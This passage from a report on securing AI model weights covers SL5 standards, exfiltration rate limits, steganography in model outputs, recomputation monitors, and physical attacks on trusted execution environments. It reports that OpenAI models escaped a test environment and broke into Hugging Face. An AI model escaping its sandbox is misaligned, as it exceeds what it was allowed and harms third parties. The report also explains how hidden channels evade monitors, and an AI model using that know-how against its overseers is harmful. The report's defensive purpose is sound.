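RAND set out detailed measures for SL5 in 2024 but considered the level impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard devoted to it. Its 43 controls concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers have to plan years ahead, and are meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The group behind the standard works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

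RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and claims developers could build SL5 facilities now with proven technology. These facilities would only run finished models, for uses such as national security and emergency response, so they avoid the harder problem of protecting weights while hundreds of researchers train and study a model. The design uses data diodes, hardware links that physically carry data in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification.

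Official standards are at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson published the first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for NIST in July 2026. It analyses threats and gaps in purpose-built AI data centres and makes basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

Developers say little about which level they have reached. Anthropic describes the weight protections in its ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, as aimed at attackers other than states. That aim roughly matches RAND's SL3, though the actual protection may differ. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed in 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and noted that none of this was public. The 2028 target suggests that nobody should assume developers have SL5 protection in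 late 2026.

Weights lose value as methods improve, even if nobody steals them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computation it originally needed. The ideas behind these improvements are also harder to guard than the weights, since an employee can explain one in a conversation.

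### Limiting outgoing data

A terabyte of weights takes time to send. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting the rate at which data could leave its systems, so that an attempt to steal the weights would either take a long time or use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security software could detect and block. The company expected the limits eventually to become low enough that an attacker who had broken in would find it very difficult to send all the weights out before being caught.

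The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. A one-terabyte file takes about 12 days to copy at one megabyte a second, and over three years at ten kilobytes a second. But RAND points out that a thief may not need the whole file. A smaller version with 4 bits per weight often works nearly as well, and some models consist of many specialised parts, a quarter of which might be enough to be dangerous.

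| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 1,000 GB | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| All weights at 4 bits | 250 GB | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 10 weeks |

The ten-kilobyte limit therefore seems to leave a much smaller margin of safety in the last row. RAND advises operators to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

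The data that researchers may take off the protected server for legitimate work also adds up. RAND suggests, as an example, that researchers should together take out less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. It then suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, more than twice the size of the 4-bit version of a one-terabyte model.

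For SL4, RAND proposes that no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size should leave a protected site each year, and answers to customers count towards that limit. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is 1.6 kilobytes a second, or about 400 tokens of text at four bytes each. If each answer appears at 50 tokens a second, the site can serve only about eight customers at a time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical.

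Minimal responses let the operator set a lower limit on outgoing data. If the API adds 20 logprobs to every token, and each takes eight bytes, the answers become about 40 times larger. The operator then has to raise the limit by about the same factor, which lets a thief send out more of the weights without exceeding it.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model can hide the weights in the model's answers, a technique called steganography. For example, the attacker and an accomplice could secretly divide the vocabulary into four groups, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Whenever several next words would be reasonable, the server picks one from the group that matches the next two bits of the weight file, so the answer looks normal to other readers. The accomplice, who has an ordinary customer account, looks up each word's group and writes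 down the bits.

If this hides an average of one bit per token, 1,000 accounts that each receive 100 tokens a second would collect 12.5 kilobytes a second. They would have the whole terabyte in two and a half years, or a quarter of the 4-bit version in 58 days. The count of bits per response near the start of this report was a loose upper limit for an outsider, who has to deduce the weights from unaltered answers. A corrupted server can come much closer to that limit because it writes the weights into the response. It could hide even more in logprobs, where nobody would notice a change in the last few digits.

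*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking a model's answers by recomputing them. A language model picks each token using random numbers, which a computer can generate from a starting value called a seed. If a trusted machine knows the prompt, the weights and the seed, it can work out which token an honest server would have chosen at each position. A server that chose other tokens to send hidden bits would fail the check. Checking takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because the trusted machine can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

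The match is never quite perfect, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. This can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how much honest servers vary, and the attacker can hide bits only within that variation. If this leaves the server a free choice between two tokens at one position in 200, the hidden channel carries 1/200 of a bit per token, and the theft that took 58 days would take 32 years.

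The researchers tested their system on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial models, and concluded that it gives strong protection with little overhead. The scheme works only if the checking machine can be trusted. That machine also needs the weights, so the operator has another copy to guard. An attacker who can choose the seed could hide information in that choice, so the seed has to come from a source the server can't control.

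A monitor that checks answers all day has a statistical problem, too. If it runs an ordinary test after every answer, random variation will eventually set off a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) takes up this problem with a kind of test that stays reliable however often someone looks at the result. Such a test can work like a bet. Say an honest server's token fails to match once in 1,000 tokens and a thief's once in 100. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each token by

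0.01 / 0.001 = 10 for a mismatch, or 0.99 / 0.999 ≈ 0.991 for a match

If the server is honest, the score has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 10,000. The thief's server reaches that score after roughly 700 tokens. A patient thief could avoid this by causing fewer mismatches, but would then send fewer bits.

### Encrypting memory while the model runs

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights even on a computer whose administrator is dishonest, for example in a rented data centre. The processor runs programs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. It uses a key that stays inside the processor to encrypt everything it writes from there to the memory chips. The operating system and other programs can't read the protected data.

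The owner of the weights also needs to know that the remote machine works this way. In a step called attestation, the processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The owner checks the signature and the hash, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. Attestation proves which code a genuine processor loaded, but not that the code is free of bugs. RAND therefore wants the code to be small, audited and unable to output anything except the model's answer.

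RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights. But RAND added that it should withstand physical attacks, and that the versions for graphics processors in 2024 didn't.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack that exploits this gap. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes a device that sits between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the current type in servers, and records everything that passes between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost under $1,000.

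The data on that connection is encrypted deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a program writes each bit of a four-bit secret to one address in turn, and the attacker records the encrypted values A, B, B, A. This narrows the secret from sixteen possibilities to two, 0110 and 1001. The researchers analysed such patterns to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. Two other physical attacks published weeks earlier exploited the same weakness, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

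With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. An owner who accepts the forged signature sends the decryption key for the weights, and the attacker uses it to decrypt them. Researchers have also used stolen attestation keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors. Owners can reduce the danger by accepting only machines they know are in a guarded building.

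AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for existing chips because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks, and SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. Confidential computing still helps against hackers who break in over a network and against other customers on the same machine. But it can't replace guards, because someone with a few minutes of physical access to the server might get around it.

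### Models on phones and other devices

When a company puts a model on a phone, the phone's owner could try to steal it. A banking app, for example, might include a 50-megabyte model that recognises forged cheques. If the model file is unencrypted, the owner can unpack the app and copy the file. If the developer encrypts it, the app still has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key or a way to get it must be on the phone. An owner with full control of the device can run the app, wait until it has loaded the model, and copy the weights from memory.

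A phone's secure hardware makes stealing the weights harder, but the owner can attack it for months without anyone noticing. Limits on outgoing data don't help, because the weights are already on the phone. Even over a network, copying 50 megabytes takes only 50 seconds at one megabyte a second.

A developer should therefore assume that someone will eventually extract any model it ships, and work out beforehand what that person would gain. The theft of a model that sharpens photographs is mostly a commercial loss. The theft of the cheque model is worse, because a forger could use its gradients to design cheques that pass. The bank can run a simple model on the phone to reject blurred pictures and keep the fraud decision on its server, although the customer then has to send the bank the picture. The developer also shouldn't ship a model trained on other customers' private records, because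 everyone who installs the app gets a copy to study.

Equipment at a customer's premises poses a similar problem on a larger scale. For the highest security level, RAND envisions tamper-resistant devices that contain the weights and run the model but have no function for exporting it. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example.

### Known leaks

RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's data centre, because outsiders already had the files.

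The best-known break-in of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its own models and they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Such credentials can also give access to weights if they open an account that holds a private model.

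The escape also shows why RAND insists on few, simple connections. OpenAI had isolated the test environment except for one service that let the models install software packages, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service. An attacker trying to steal weights could exploit a similar flaw.

The small number of publicly known leaks is weak evidence that theft is rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and RAND's national security experts said the public never hears about most of the major state attacks they know of.

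### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their weights, and there are good reasons to do so. A hospital can run a public model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Customers can keep using a version they have tested, even if the developer would rather retire it. Outside researchers can look for flaws with full access, and many of the experiments in this report were possible only because Llama, Pythia and other models were public.

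The objection is that publication can't be undone. If someone finds that a published model helps criminals write malicious software, the developer can't withdraw it or make anyone keep its safeguards. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argues that Chinese companies' habit of releasing weights risks spreading dangerous abilities widely. How much a release adds to the danger depends on what people can already download. Unlike a small translation model, the first model that can do serious harm could add a great deal. The developer of such a model has good reason to wait, because it can still publish later.

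Guarding a copy of a public model is pointless, but a company that fine-tunes the model on private data has something new to protect. This is the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. With LoRA, the fine-tuning method mentioned earlier, the difference is a small separate file called an adapter. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA can store the change as two tables of 4,096 by 16, which hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 per cent.

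At ten kilobytes a second, someone can steal a 50-megabyte adapter in 83 minutes, so a limit on transfer speed that protects a huge model hardly protects the adapter. The company has to rely on encryption, strict access controls and careful deletion.

The adapter can also make private training data easier to find. A thief who has it can run a sentence x through both models and compare the probabilities:

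gain = log P_tuned(x) − log P_public(x)

A common proverb gets a high probability from both the public model and the tuned one, so its gain is near zero. If the public model gives a sentence about a named patient a probability of one in a trillion and the tuned model gives it one in a hundred, the sentence was very probably in the private data. The thief can use the public model to separate what the company's fine-tuning added from what was already there. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model should remove names before training and guard the adapter as strictly as the records. If it later has to erase a patient's record, it should also delete every adapter trained on that record, including backups, and train a new one without it.
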